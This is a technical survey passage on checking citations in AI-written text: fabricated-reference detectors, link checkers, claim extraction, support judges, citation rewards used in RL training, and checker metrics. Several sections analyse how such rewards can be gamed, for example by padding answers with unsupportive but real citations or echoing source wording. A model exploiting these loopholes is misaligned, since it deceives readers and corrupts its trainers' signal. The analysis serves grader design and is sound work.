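Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, built a test set of 2,526 references, some real and some with one of 14 kinds of fault. The faults range from a DOI that doesn't exist to a real title with one word changed. The results below come from a public portion with 1,119 references. (Their "false positives" are real references that a checker wrongly flags, which are false negatives in the terms used earlier.)

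| Checker | Faulty references caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | 22% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 91% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% |
| Rule-based database checker, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for uncertain cases | 99% | 4% |

The last result is probably too good, because Kim and colleagues developed the rule-based checker alongside the test set. They treat the result as an upper bound.

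Tools such as *CheckIfExist* (2026) query several databases, but each database lacks some real papers, so the rule for combining their results matters. Kim and colleagues compared two fixed rules on the same databases. Flagging a reference after a single miss wrongly flagged 73% of real ones, while flagging only when the databases agreed wrongly flagged 5%. GPT-5.1 also tended to flag a reference after one miss, so giving it access to databases increased its false alarms. Checking from memory works especially badly on recent work. Without databases, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of real papers from 2024 and 2025.

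When invented references are rare, even a fairly accurate checker produces mostly false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 references were invented, a checker with the error rates of Claude Opus 4.7 would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 151, so only about one flag in nine would be right. In training, where a model may invent a large share of its references, missing an invented reference matters more.

Passing a database lookup is also weak evidence that a citation exists. Naboulsi hand-checked 20 citations that the lookup had accepted and found that 8 were invented. On another sample of 50, the lookup agreed with hand labels only 46% of the time, and adding an LLM judge with web search raised agreement to 96%. But that sample contained few invented citations, and on a harder sample about a fifth of the judge's "invented" verdicts were wrong. The judge also changed partway through its 31,980 verdicts.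 The share it called invented rose from 37% to 49% and stayed there, although the mix of citations was nearly the same. The large differences between conditions in the study are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute rates, which are rough.

### Links from commercial models

Rao and colleagues examined about 23,000 links from ten commercial systems' answers to 100 research questions. Between 5% and 18% of the links didn't resolve, and 3% to 13% were probably invented. The table shows six of the systems.

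| System | Links | Not resolving | Probably invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |

Deep research agents search the web over many steps and write long reports. Together, the two agents tested invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that only had a search tool. But nearly three-quarters of the agents' links came from Gemini, and OpenAI's agent did better than the average search model, so this is weak evidence against agents in general. All of these systems are fairly old, and newer ones may do better.

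The two columns of failures have different likely causes. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's agent had once led to real pages, which suggests that it found them through an outdated search index. In all four of OpenAI's search models, every dead link appeared to be invented, which would fit models writing addresses from memory. A builder would fix the first problem with a fresher index and the second by allowing only links to pages the model has opened.

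On a second set of questions, GPT-5.1 produced 46 links per question, of which 8.5% were dead, while Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 11, of which 4.2% were dead. Rao and colleagues took these links from the providers' search records, so the dead ones may reflect the search tools more than the models' own writing.

### Giving the model a link checker

The same team released *urlhealth*, an 83-line link checker. It requests the page and checks the Wayback Machine, then labels the link as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. Three models could call it while answering 435 questions and replace any links that failed.

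| Model | Not resolving, without → with the tool | Unknown with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% → 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% → 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% → 0.8% | 20.2% |

The reductions are large, but the final figures are probably a little too low. The paper's breakdown labels 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented, which is inconsistent with only 0.6% failing to resolve. The tool also left between a tenth and a fifth of the links unclassified, and it only helps a model that acts on the results. In an early trial, the small model GPT-5-nano kept proposing already flagged links for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links were not live.

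### Screening at conferences in 2026

Academic conferences had to use these checks on real submissions. According to Kim and colleagues, the company GPTZero found invented citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted after peer review at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

ICLR (2026), another large machine-learning conference, screened submissions with bibliographic databases and web search. The system wrongly flagged many real references, including one whose authors had translated a non-English title into English. At least three people therefore reviewed each paper with a flagged reference. The organisers rejected every paper confirmed to contain an invented reference and let authors appeal. ACL, a conference on language technology, ran its 2026 check after accepting papers. Experts reviewed the automatic flags and confirmed non-existent references in more than 100 papers,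 which the organisers then decided to reject.

Human review seems necessary with the current tools. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports a test that the makers of a rival checker ran on references from published papers. GPT-5.2 caught about 78% of 467 fakes but flagged 1,380 of 2,889 genuine references. Gemini 3 Pro flagged fewer genuine references but missed 116 of the fakes.

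Conferences also have to decide what counts as a fabricated reference. Some checkers flag a real paper listed under the wrong conference, and others accept it. Kim and colleagues found that this choice changed which checker performed best. People designing a training reward face the same choice, and a grader that treats every wrong detail as fabrication would penalize a careless reference as heavily as a made-up one.

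### Real sources that don't support the claim

A grader can turn lookup results into a score that doesn't reward padding. Abu Ahmad and colleagues use the score 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of a text's references that are real. R is the number of real references divided by the median number of references across all models, which was 5 in their study, and is capped at 1.

| References in the text | P | R | Score |
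|---|---|---|---|
| 5, all real | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 20, of which 5 real | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 1, real | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.33 |

Adding an invented reference to a text with some real ones always lowers this score, and real references beyond the fifth can't raise a perfect score. But a text that cites five famous papers on an unrelated subject would also score 1.00. The easiest way to pass an existence check is to cite a real page, whether or not it supports the claim. A model that has memorised a few well-known references can do that without searching.

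The link-checking experiment left the same gap, because a model could pass by replacing a link that *urlhealth* flagged with any working page on the subject. Rao and colleagues measured whether the final links worked, so their results don't show how many of the replacements supported the sentences they were attached to. Naboulsi had planned to count real works cited for claims they don't make, but the judge was instructed to ignore whether the claim was supported, and it never recorded such a case. In the commercial reports that Onweller and colleagues tested, citing a real source that didn't support the claim was by far the more common failure.

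To check a claim against its citation, the grader must open the source and confirm that it is the right one. *RefVerifier* downloads each paper and compares the title on the first page with the reference before it checks any claim. Without that step, a correct citation could fail because the grader had read the wrong paper.

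## Checking that the source supports the claim

A grader that has found the right source still has to decide whether it supports the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual standard, called Attributable to Identified Sources. A passage P supports a sentence s if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". The reader may do a little reasoning. For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968 supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out. The standard does not require P to be true or to come from a good source.

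Two papers turned this idea into scores. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) had people check search engines' answers by hand, and found that citations fully supported only 58.7% of Bing Chat's statements. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) then automated the check with an entailment model, in a benchmark called ALCE. Its citation recall is the share of sentences that follow from their cited passages, joined together. Its citation precision is the share of citations that pass a further test. A citation fails if the cited passages together don't support the sentence, or if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the other citations support it without that one. Both scores apply to the text, unlike the precision and recall defined earlier, which apply to a checker.

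Support checks still follow much the same procedure. The grader extracts the claims, matches each to its citations, fetches the source, chooses a passage to compare, judges whether the passage supports the claim, and combines the verdicts into a score. The choices at each step can change the score a lot, even when the text and its sources stay the same.

### Extracting the claims

The simplest unit to check is the sentence, which ALCE uses. But a sentence may contain several claims. If one gives a drug's dose and its approval date, and the source supports only the dose, the whole sentence fails. Checking the two claims separately would pass the dose and fail the date.

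Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, use the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This divides into a claim about each state, but it could be split further to produce "California exists". Such trivial claims nearly always pass, so a grader that splits more finely may give the same text a higher score.

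A claim can also lose its meaning when the grader takes it out of its paragraph. "He was 25 years old" can't be checked without knowing who and when. The missing context is harder to notice in one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, where a sentence describes John Smith defending government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles. An extractor might reduce this to "John Smith supports government regulations", which could fail because he opposes regulation of healthcare. They suggest also checking a version with as much context as possible, and treating the missing context as important only if the verdict changes.

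The claim extractor Claimify checks sentences for ambiguity. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" might mean that both companies did both things, or that each did one. If the context doesn't settle which, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. That is reasonable for fact-checking, where a verdict on the wrong reading would be unfair. But in a grader, an ambiguous sentence then isn't penalized, so the builder should at least record how many sentences the extractor dropped.

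### Attaching claims to citations

Writers often put one citation at the end of several sentences, and the grader has to guess how far back it reaches. Onweller and colleagues apply the citation to every uncited sentence before it in the passage. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests 14 models on clinical questions and applies each citation to the k claims before it, stopping at the previous citation. Its main results use k = 1.

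Suppose a paragraph makes three claims and ends with a citation that supports only the last. If the grader applies the citation only to the last claim (k = 1), it finds one supported claim and two uncited ones. If it applies the citation to the whole paragraph, it finds one supported claim and two unsupported ones. The share of cited claims that are supported is 100% in the first case and 33% in the second.

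When a sentence has several citations, each source may support only part of it. For example, one might give a system's accuracy and another a different system's speed. *RefVerifier* assigns each citation its own part of the sentence, along with any neighbouring sentences that rely on the same source. ALCE instead joins the cited passages, but *ALiiCE* (2024) points out that the joined text may be too long for the entailment model. It also describes a sentence with two citations, one supporting all of it and the other only half. ALCE counts the second as redundant, although a reader might well find it useful.

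Some sentences don't need their own citation. The classification prompt in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) sorts uncited sentences into five groups: sentences covered by a citation in the same section, sentences that rely on an earlier section, recaps, common knowledge and similar statements, and specific claims with no source. Only the last group is clearly at fault. A grader without these categories would penalise every summary paragraph.

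The builder can avoid much of this guesswork by making the model mark its claims. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained a small model to search the web and scientific papers and write reports with citations. The model wraps each claim in a tag that names the retrieved snippet cited as its source, so a program can extract each claim together with its snippet.

### Fetching the source and choosing a passage

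The grader can read a stored copy of what the model retrieved or fetch the page again. A stored copy is faster to use and remains available if the page goes offline. It also shows what the model retrieved, while a fresh copy shows what a reader will find now, which may be different. If the page won't open, the grader should report that it couldn't assess the claim. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) records this outcome separately from unsupported claims and claims without a source.

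Next, the grader has to find the relevant part of the source. Of the papers that Schreieder and colleagues surveyed, 43% cite evidence as whole documents and 40% as paragraphs. This step was easier in ALCE because its sources were already split into 100-word passages. Builders often shorten long web pages to save money. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) describes a grader that had a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, summarise each page before the judge read it. A summary can easily leave out the figure the claim depends on. Checking only a paper's abstract has the same weakness. *SemanticCite* (2025) notes that abstracts rarely mention experimental conditions or the limits of the population studied.

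The clinical test by Zhang and colleagues shows how much a verdict depends on the passage the judge sees. The models answered 222 questions from four medical guidelines and had to attach a word-for-word quote to every claim. A judge then saw only the question, the claim and its quotes. Claude Opus 5 supplied genuine quotes for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. When the team searched for better quotes in the guideline sections the model had read, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. For GPT-5.4, it rose from 75.6% to 92.7%. So for nearly half of Claude's claims, the guidelines contained full support that the model hadn't quoted. A grader that picks the wrong passages would likewise fail claims that the source supports.

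Support for a claim can also be spread over two passages. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports two cases in which a pair of passages together supported a claim, but the judge marked each one as only partial support. The judge should therefore see all the chosen passages together before giving a verdict.

### Judging support

Any judge the builder picks will make some errors, and its verdicts need a scale. ALCE uses two verdicts, support or no support. Onweller and colleagues also use two, and fail a claim if the source contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves the judge uncertain. *LongCite* (2024), a project on citing long documents, gives 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.

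Partial support is so common that the choice of how to count it can decide the result. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, includes an audit of 4,649 citations whose identifiers led to real papers. The papers fully supported 37.4% of the claims, partly supported 46.7% and did not support 15.9%. A strict grader, who counts only full support, would report 37%. A lenient grader, who also counts partial support, would report 84%, and one who gives half credit for it would report about 61%. Claude Opus 5 had an even wider gap in the clinical test, scoring 37.1% on the strict standard and 97.7% on the lenient one.

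"Partial" also covers two different faults. A source that supports most of a claim may not mention the rest, or it may contradict it. Contradiction is worse for the reader. Zhang and colleagues give it a separate verdict, which seems worth copying, because a judge that only estimates how much of a sentence matches the source may treat a wrong number as a minor error.

### Combining the verdicts

The score depends heavily on which claims the grader counts. Suppose a report makes 20 factual claims and cites sources for 12 of them. The grader can open the sources for 10 and finds full support for 8. The report scores 80% if the grader counts only the claims whose sources opened, 67% if the grader counts every cited claim, and 40% if the grader counts all 20.

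| Claims counted | Score |
|---|---|
| Those whose source the grader could assess | 8/10 = 80% |
| Those with a citation | 8/12 = 67% |
| All factual claims | 8/20 = 40% |

The first two scores can rise when a model leaves its doubtful claims uncited, and the first can also rise when it cites pages the grader can't open. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* therefore bases its main score on all material claims. It also reports the first score, always alongside the share of claims the grader could assess (here 10 out of 20). In the clinical test, Claude Haiku 4.5's quotes fully supported about 44% of the claims that had a genuine quote, but only 25% of all its claims.

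Scoring every sentence causes a problem because some, such as transitions, need no evidence. Gao and colleagues gave every uncited sentence a 0, reasoning that almost all sentences in their data needed a citation. *LongCite* has a judge decide whether a sentence needs a citation, and gives the full 1 point to those that don't. This is fairer, but each of those sentences then raises the average. Leaving them out of the count avoids both penalizing them and inflating the average. The factuality score in *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports, counts only claims that require outside evidence.

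### The citation reward in DR Tulu

A benchmark can report several of these numbers side by side, but a training run needs one. Shao and colleagues rewarded DR Tulu's citations with

reward = 0.6 × F + 0.4 × V

V is the share of the distinct snippet labels in the answer that match a snippet the model really retrieved, or 0 if the answer has no citations. It is therefore an existence check. F is the average, over all claims, of

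F1 = 2rp / (r + p)

where r is the support score and p the relevance score. For a cited claim, an LLM judge reads the cited snippets joined together. It sets r to 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support or 0 for none, and sets p to 1 if the snippets are relevant or 0 if they aren't. For an uncited claim, p is always 1, and r is 1 if the judge thinks the claim needs no citation and 0 if it does. If r and p are both 0, so is F1.

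The relevance score p adds very little protection beyond the support score r. When r is 0, F1 is 0 whatever p is. When r is above 0, the snippets support at least part of the claim, so a consistent judge will also call them relevant. In practice, F1 equals the support score, except that partial support earns 0.67 instead of 0.5. ALCE's precision is a stronger check because it tests each citation separately. DR Tulu's reward doesn't penalize a useless citation next to a good one, as long as the judge still finds full support in the joined text.

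Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, adapted this reward to train another research agent. They kept the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the half credit for partial support. They told the judge to label a statement "partially supported" when the snippet supports more than half of it, but a small portion is missing from the snippet or contradicts it. Even "fully supported" requires support for only "most information in the statement".

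### A worked example

Suppose a model writes a short answer about Taylor series and cites one textbook passage. The passage gives the formula, defines the series as an infinite sum and explains how it is used to approximate functions near a point. The table applies the DeepRubric scale to five sentences.

| Sentence | Cited? | Likely verdict | r | p | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coefficients come from the function's derivatives at one point. | yes | full support | 1 | 1 | 1 |
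| A Taylor series is a finite sum of terms used to approximate a function near a point. | yes | partial support | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Brook Taylor published the series in 1715. | yes | no support | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The series for the exponential function converges everywhere. | no | needs a citation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| An example will make this clearer. | no | needs no citation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average F1 is (1 + 0.67 + 0 + 0 + 1)/5, or 0.53. The snippet exists, so V is 1, and the reward is 0.6 × 0.53 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.72.

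The second sentence is the false claim that Leung and colleagues planted in their test report. It scores 0.67 because most of its wording matches the passage, while two true sentences score zero. The zeros are defensible because a citation score measures support, not truth. The 0.67 is harder to defend because the passage contradicts the sentence's main point, and a judge with only two verdicts would probably have failed it.

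If every sentence makes a factual claim and every citation leads to a real snippet, but no snippet supports any of the claims, then F is 0 and V is 1, so the answer still scores 0.4. Citing one real snippet throughout the answer is enough to get this score, because V counts distinct labels.

How much this matters depends on the other answers to the same question. DR Tulu's training used a version of GRPO with eight answers per question, so if all eight earn the 0.4, it cancels out. If some answers have no citations at all, those with a useless citation gain an advantage. The F1 term doesn't correct this, because a factual claim scores 0 whether it has no citation or one that fails to support it. When a model has no evidence for a claim, this reward gives it no reason to leave the claim uncited, and a lenient judge might even give the citation half credit.

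Zhu and colleagues changed the second term to

V × m × (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n)

Here m is the share of cited claims that pass a minimum length, d measures how evenly the citations are spread through the answer, and n is the number of distinct valid citations divided by six, capped at 1. The Taylor series answer would get about 0.62 under this version, since all its citations point to one snippet. An answer with a single useless citation would get about 0.3, but one with six useless citations, spread evenly, would again get 0.4. Length, position and number are all surface features, so this version discourages the laziest answers by rewarding a model for adding citations, whether or not they support anything.

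The citation reward is only part of each model's total reward. DeepRubric gives it a weight of 0.2, compared with 0.5 for a list of criteria about the report's content, so the 0.4 floor contributes 0.08 to the total. A format score, which includes a bonus for having citations, also has a weight of 0.2.

Checking that sources support claims also takes a lot of computation. Each DR Tulu training step produced 256 answers, and each cited claim needs two verdicts. If each answer made 30 cited claims, that would be about 15,000 verdicts per step. Shao and colleagues switched the citation reward off after 650 steps because it had levelled off and computing it was slowing training dramatically. They switched it on again from step 3,350 to step 4,000 after citation quality fell.

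### Fourteen models as research agents

Onweller and colleagues ran the whole procedure on reports from 14 models. Each model answered questions from two existing benchmarks, working as an agent with web search. The table shows eight of them, and the last two listed are open-weight.

| Model | Links that work | Relevant page | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
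| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Links worked more than 94% of the time for 12 of the 14 models, but a good score for links or relevance is weak evidence that the sources support the claims. GPT-5.4 had the best link score and the second-best relevance score, yet the pages it cited supported fewer than half of its claims.

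The open-weight results are less reliable, because those models often failed to produce a report with citations. Pixtral Large produced one for only 16.7% of questions. The paper describes 130 questions, but every success rate it reports is a multiple of one-thirtieth, so each model was probably tested on about 30. If so, Pixtral's scores come from five reports.

Onweller and colleagues also suggest that models that cite more are less accurate. GPT-5 Mini, with 1,272 cited claims, had the lowest support score of the commercial models. But this pattern comes mostly from comparing OpenAI's models with Anthropic's, which differ in many other ways. The paper's second experiment gives better evidence because it varies how much a single model searches.

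### More searching, less support

In that experiment, two models answered under a limit on tool calls, mainly searches and page visits. The limit rose from 2 to 150.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
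| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper's headline drop of about 42% is the average of these two falls, so it is also in percentage points. Links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, so a grader that checked only those would have missed the decline.

Onweller and colleagues blame the decline on information overload: the models mix up facts as they gather more sources. That is plausible, but the two models declined differently. More than half of GPT-5.4's total drop came between 2 and 10 tool calls. It then changed little up to 100 calls, before dropping again. Claude declined gradually and had almost levelled off by 50. Onweller and colleagues don't report how many claims each percentage is based on, and a report written after two tool calls probably has few citations, so the high starting points are uncertain.

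The grader may also have lowered the scores by cutting pages short. For the relevance check, it read only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. The paper gives no limit for the support check, but if both judges read the same shortened text, some claims will have failed because their evidence came after the cut. A page's subject is usually clear from the first few paragraphs, whereas a particular figure may be much further down. Cutting the page would therefore lower support scores far more than relevance scores, which is the pattern in both tables. It could also exaggerate the effect of searching, if longer searches lead to longer documents such as official reports. Scores may also be lower because the grader treats a citation as covering all the uncited sentences before it, and some of those could be the model's own remarks.

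These problems probably don't explain the differences between models as easily. The same procedure gave Claude Opus 4.5 a support score 29 points higher than GPT-5.4's, and the method alone could produce that gap only if the two models cited very different kinds of page or placed their citations very differently. The absolute figures are less secure. Searching the full text of every cited page for each claim that failed would be one way to test them. When Zhang and colleagues did something similar with their guidelines, they found full support for about three-quarters of the claims that Claude Opus 5 had failed to support with its own quotes.

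## Choosing a support checker and measuring its errors

A support score depends on the checker as well as the text. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five checkers on the same AI-written answers to scientific questions. The share of citations the checkers marked as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, largely because the stricter checkers rejected many citations that were fine. So anyone building a grader needs to know how a checker works and which mistakes it makes.

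### Types of checker

| Type | How it compares a claim with its source | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Divides the number of distinct words in both texts by the number in either (the Jaccard score) | Almost nothing |
| Embedding similarity | Turns each text into a vector and measures how closely the vectors point the same way | A small model |
| Entailment model | Reads the two texts together and estimates the probability that the claim follows | A small model, once per pair |
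| Purpose-built checker | Does the same after training on documents paired with claims | A small or medium-sized model, once per pair |
| LLM judge | Reads a prompt containing both texts and writes a verdict or score | About 100 times the cost of the other types in one 2026 audit |

BERTScore measures how similar two texts are. It gives each word a vector that depends on its context, matches each word to the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities.

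Overlap and similarity measure only how alike two texts are, so they can miss a small change that reverses the meaning. For example, if "an infinite" is changed to "a finite" in the sentence "A Taylor series is an infinite sum of terms used to approximate functions near a point", the two versions still share 13 of their 16 distinct words, a Jaccard score of 0.81. Goo and colleagues found the same problem in a set of scientific claims, where the average overlap was 0.064 for passages that supported a claim and 0.055 for passages that refuted it. A purpose-built checker gave an average probability of support of 0.83 for the supporting passages and 0.50 for the refuting ones.

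The best-known purpose-built checker is MiniCheck, which was trained on synthetic pairs of documents and claims. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), it matched GPT-4 at checking claims against documents, despite being a small model. Its accuracy depends on the subject. In *FISCAL* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter version had a recall of only 39% to 58% on three sets of financial claims. Further training on financial data raised recall from 46% to 58% on one set and from 39% to 47% on another.

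Without the source, an LLM judge's verdict is close to a guess. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe an assistant that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then told the user that the passages didn't give the cost. A judge given only this answer found no error in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, the same judge pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

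On a larger benchmark, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.57 to 0.59 without the source and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing scores 0.5. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but using it didn't come close to making up for the missing source. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judges found 98% as many errors as they did with all of it.

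### AUROC and Cohen's kappa

Most checkers produce a score, and the builder chooses a threshold above which a citation passes. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate supported from unsupported claims without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, with ties counted as half. Suppose two supported claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and two unsupported ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The supported claim scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and the maximum is 1, when every supported claim scores higher than every unsupported one.

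Checkers with the same AUROC can behave very differently in use. Goo and colleagues' tests on 208 hand-labelled scientific claims included three such checkers.

| Checker | AUROC | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore, a purpose-built checker | 0.88 | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-4o as LLM judge | 0.87 | 54% | 8% |
| DeBERTa entailment model | 0.90 | 75% | 3% |

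All three separate supported from unsupported claims about equally well, so most of the difference between them comes from where each threshold is set. A builder can change a threshold but can't do much about a low AUROC.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of verdicts agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which they agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. The strict checker in the first section agreed with the careful reader on 85 of 100 citations. It accepted 35% of them and the reader accepted 40%, so chance agreement is 0.35 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.60, or 0.53. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.53)/0.47, or 0.68.

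Kappa can be low even when two checkers nearly always agree. AttrScore and GPT-4o gave the same verdict on 92% of 300 citations from deployed systems, but their kappa was only 0.26. Both accepted more than 93% of the citations, so they would have agreed on about 90% by chance. The low kappa still reflects a real problem, because the two rarely flagged the same citations. Across the three checkers in the table, one checker accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another flagged.

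Similar averages can hide disagreement too. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a university policy assistant whose developers had people and GPT-5.4 rate how well its answers kept to the retrieved documents. On a scale from 0 to 2, people averaged 1.63 and GPT-5.4 averaged 1.67, but kappa between them was only 0.40.

### Eight scorers on the same claims

*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compares eight automatic scorers with human judgments of whether a source supports a sentence. The table gives the AUROC of five of them. The two entailment models are named after their training data. MNLI contains pairs of sentences from many kinds of writing, and FEVER contains claims to check against Wikipedia.

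| Test set | Average source length | Word overlap | BERTScore | MNLI model | FEVER model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 103 words | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 321 words | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 82 words | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 174 words | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
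| HAGRID (long answers) | short quotes | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The MNLI model was the best of the eight on AttributedQA but near chance on LFQA, where BERTScore was best. A grader that uses BERTScore opens the source, so it is running a provenance check. But BERTScore measures how closely the wording matches, which is a surface feature of the two texts taken together. A grader can therefore open a source without testing whether it supports the claim.

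BERTScore probably did well on LFQA because unsupported sentences there tend to use different words from their sources; even plain word overlap reached 0.80. On VitaminC, a set of short edited claims, BERTScore fell to 0.60 and word overlap to 0.62, while the two entailment models and MiniCheck scored 0.81 to 0.89. An optimizer could also raise a similarity score by surrounding a false claim with phrases from the source.

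Other entailment models did better than the MNLI model on LFQA, so its failure there doesn't rule out entailment models in general. On the same sentences, the FEVER model scored 0.72 and MiniCheck 0.85, and the gap between MiniCheck and BERTScore was small enough that it could be due to chance. Long answers don't explain the failure either, since the MNLI model scored best on HAGRID, which also has long answers.

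Long sources are a more likely cause. LFQA sources average 14 sentences, and a model trained on pairs of single sentences may do poorly when the support is spread across several. HAGRID's answers are similar, but its sources are short quotes. Doubling the amount of text the MNLI model could read left its score at 0.53, so truncation isn't the cause. Length can't fully explain the scores either, because on sources of 89 to 180 words, the model scored 0.93 on AttributedQA and only 0.60 on ExpertQA.

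Past results are also a poor guide to which scorer will work best on a new kind of text. Ding and colleagues picked the scorer with the best average on three of their first four test sets, then used it on the fourth. They did this for each of the four sets, and the chosen scorer fell short of the best one by 0.17 on average. Using MiniCheck every time would have reduced the shortfall to 0.04. MiniCheck is therefore a reasonable default, although it was the best scorer on only 6 of the 17 sets they eventually tried.

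They also used Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge, on 120 items from each of the first four sets. It scored between 0.73 and 0.92 and did not collapse as the MNLI model did, but it was clearly ahead only on ExpertQA. 15% of its replies contained no usable score, so its results are too favourable if those were the hard cases.

Mixing checker types can save money. *GauntletScore* describes a checker that sends a claim to an expensive model only when a cheap one is unsure. In a test on 495 claims, this changed the cost more than the accuracy. The two models were about equally accurate but made different errors, so swapping one for the other could change what a grader rewards.

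### Eight LLM judges on 624 citations

Leung and colleagues tested eight LLM judges on the report in which they had planted errors. The report yielded 624 claim-citation pairs, and each judge decided whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim.

| Judge | Cost relative to cheapest | Relevance, F1 | Support, F1 | Support, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
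| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

On support, the differences in F1 are within the margin of error, so the most expensive judges had no clear advantage. On relevance, all eight judges were too strict. They passed 43% to 72% of the sources, compared with 79% in the reference labels. The prompt may partly explain this, because it asked whether the source provided supporting information, which overlaps with the support check.

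The judges had similar F1 scores on support but differed widely in strictness. Their false negative rates ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B. Combining these rates with the F1 scores and the roughly 115 supported pairs gives approximate counts of each judge's errors.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on this benchmark | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Supported pairs rejected | 21 of 115 | 54 of 115 |
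| Unsupported pairs accepted | 71 of 509 | 12 of 509 |
| F1 if 60% of pairs were supported | 0.86 | 0.69 |

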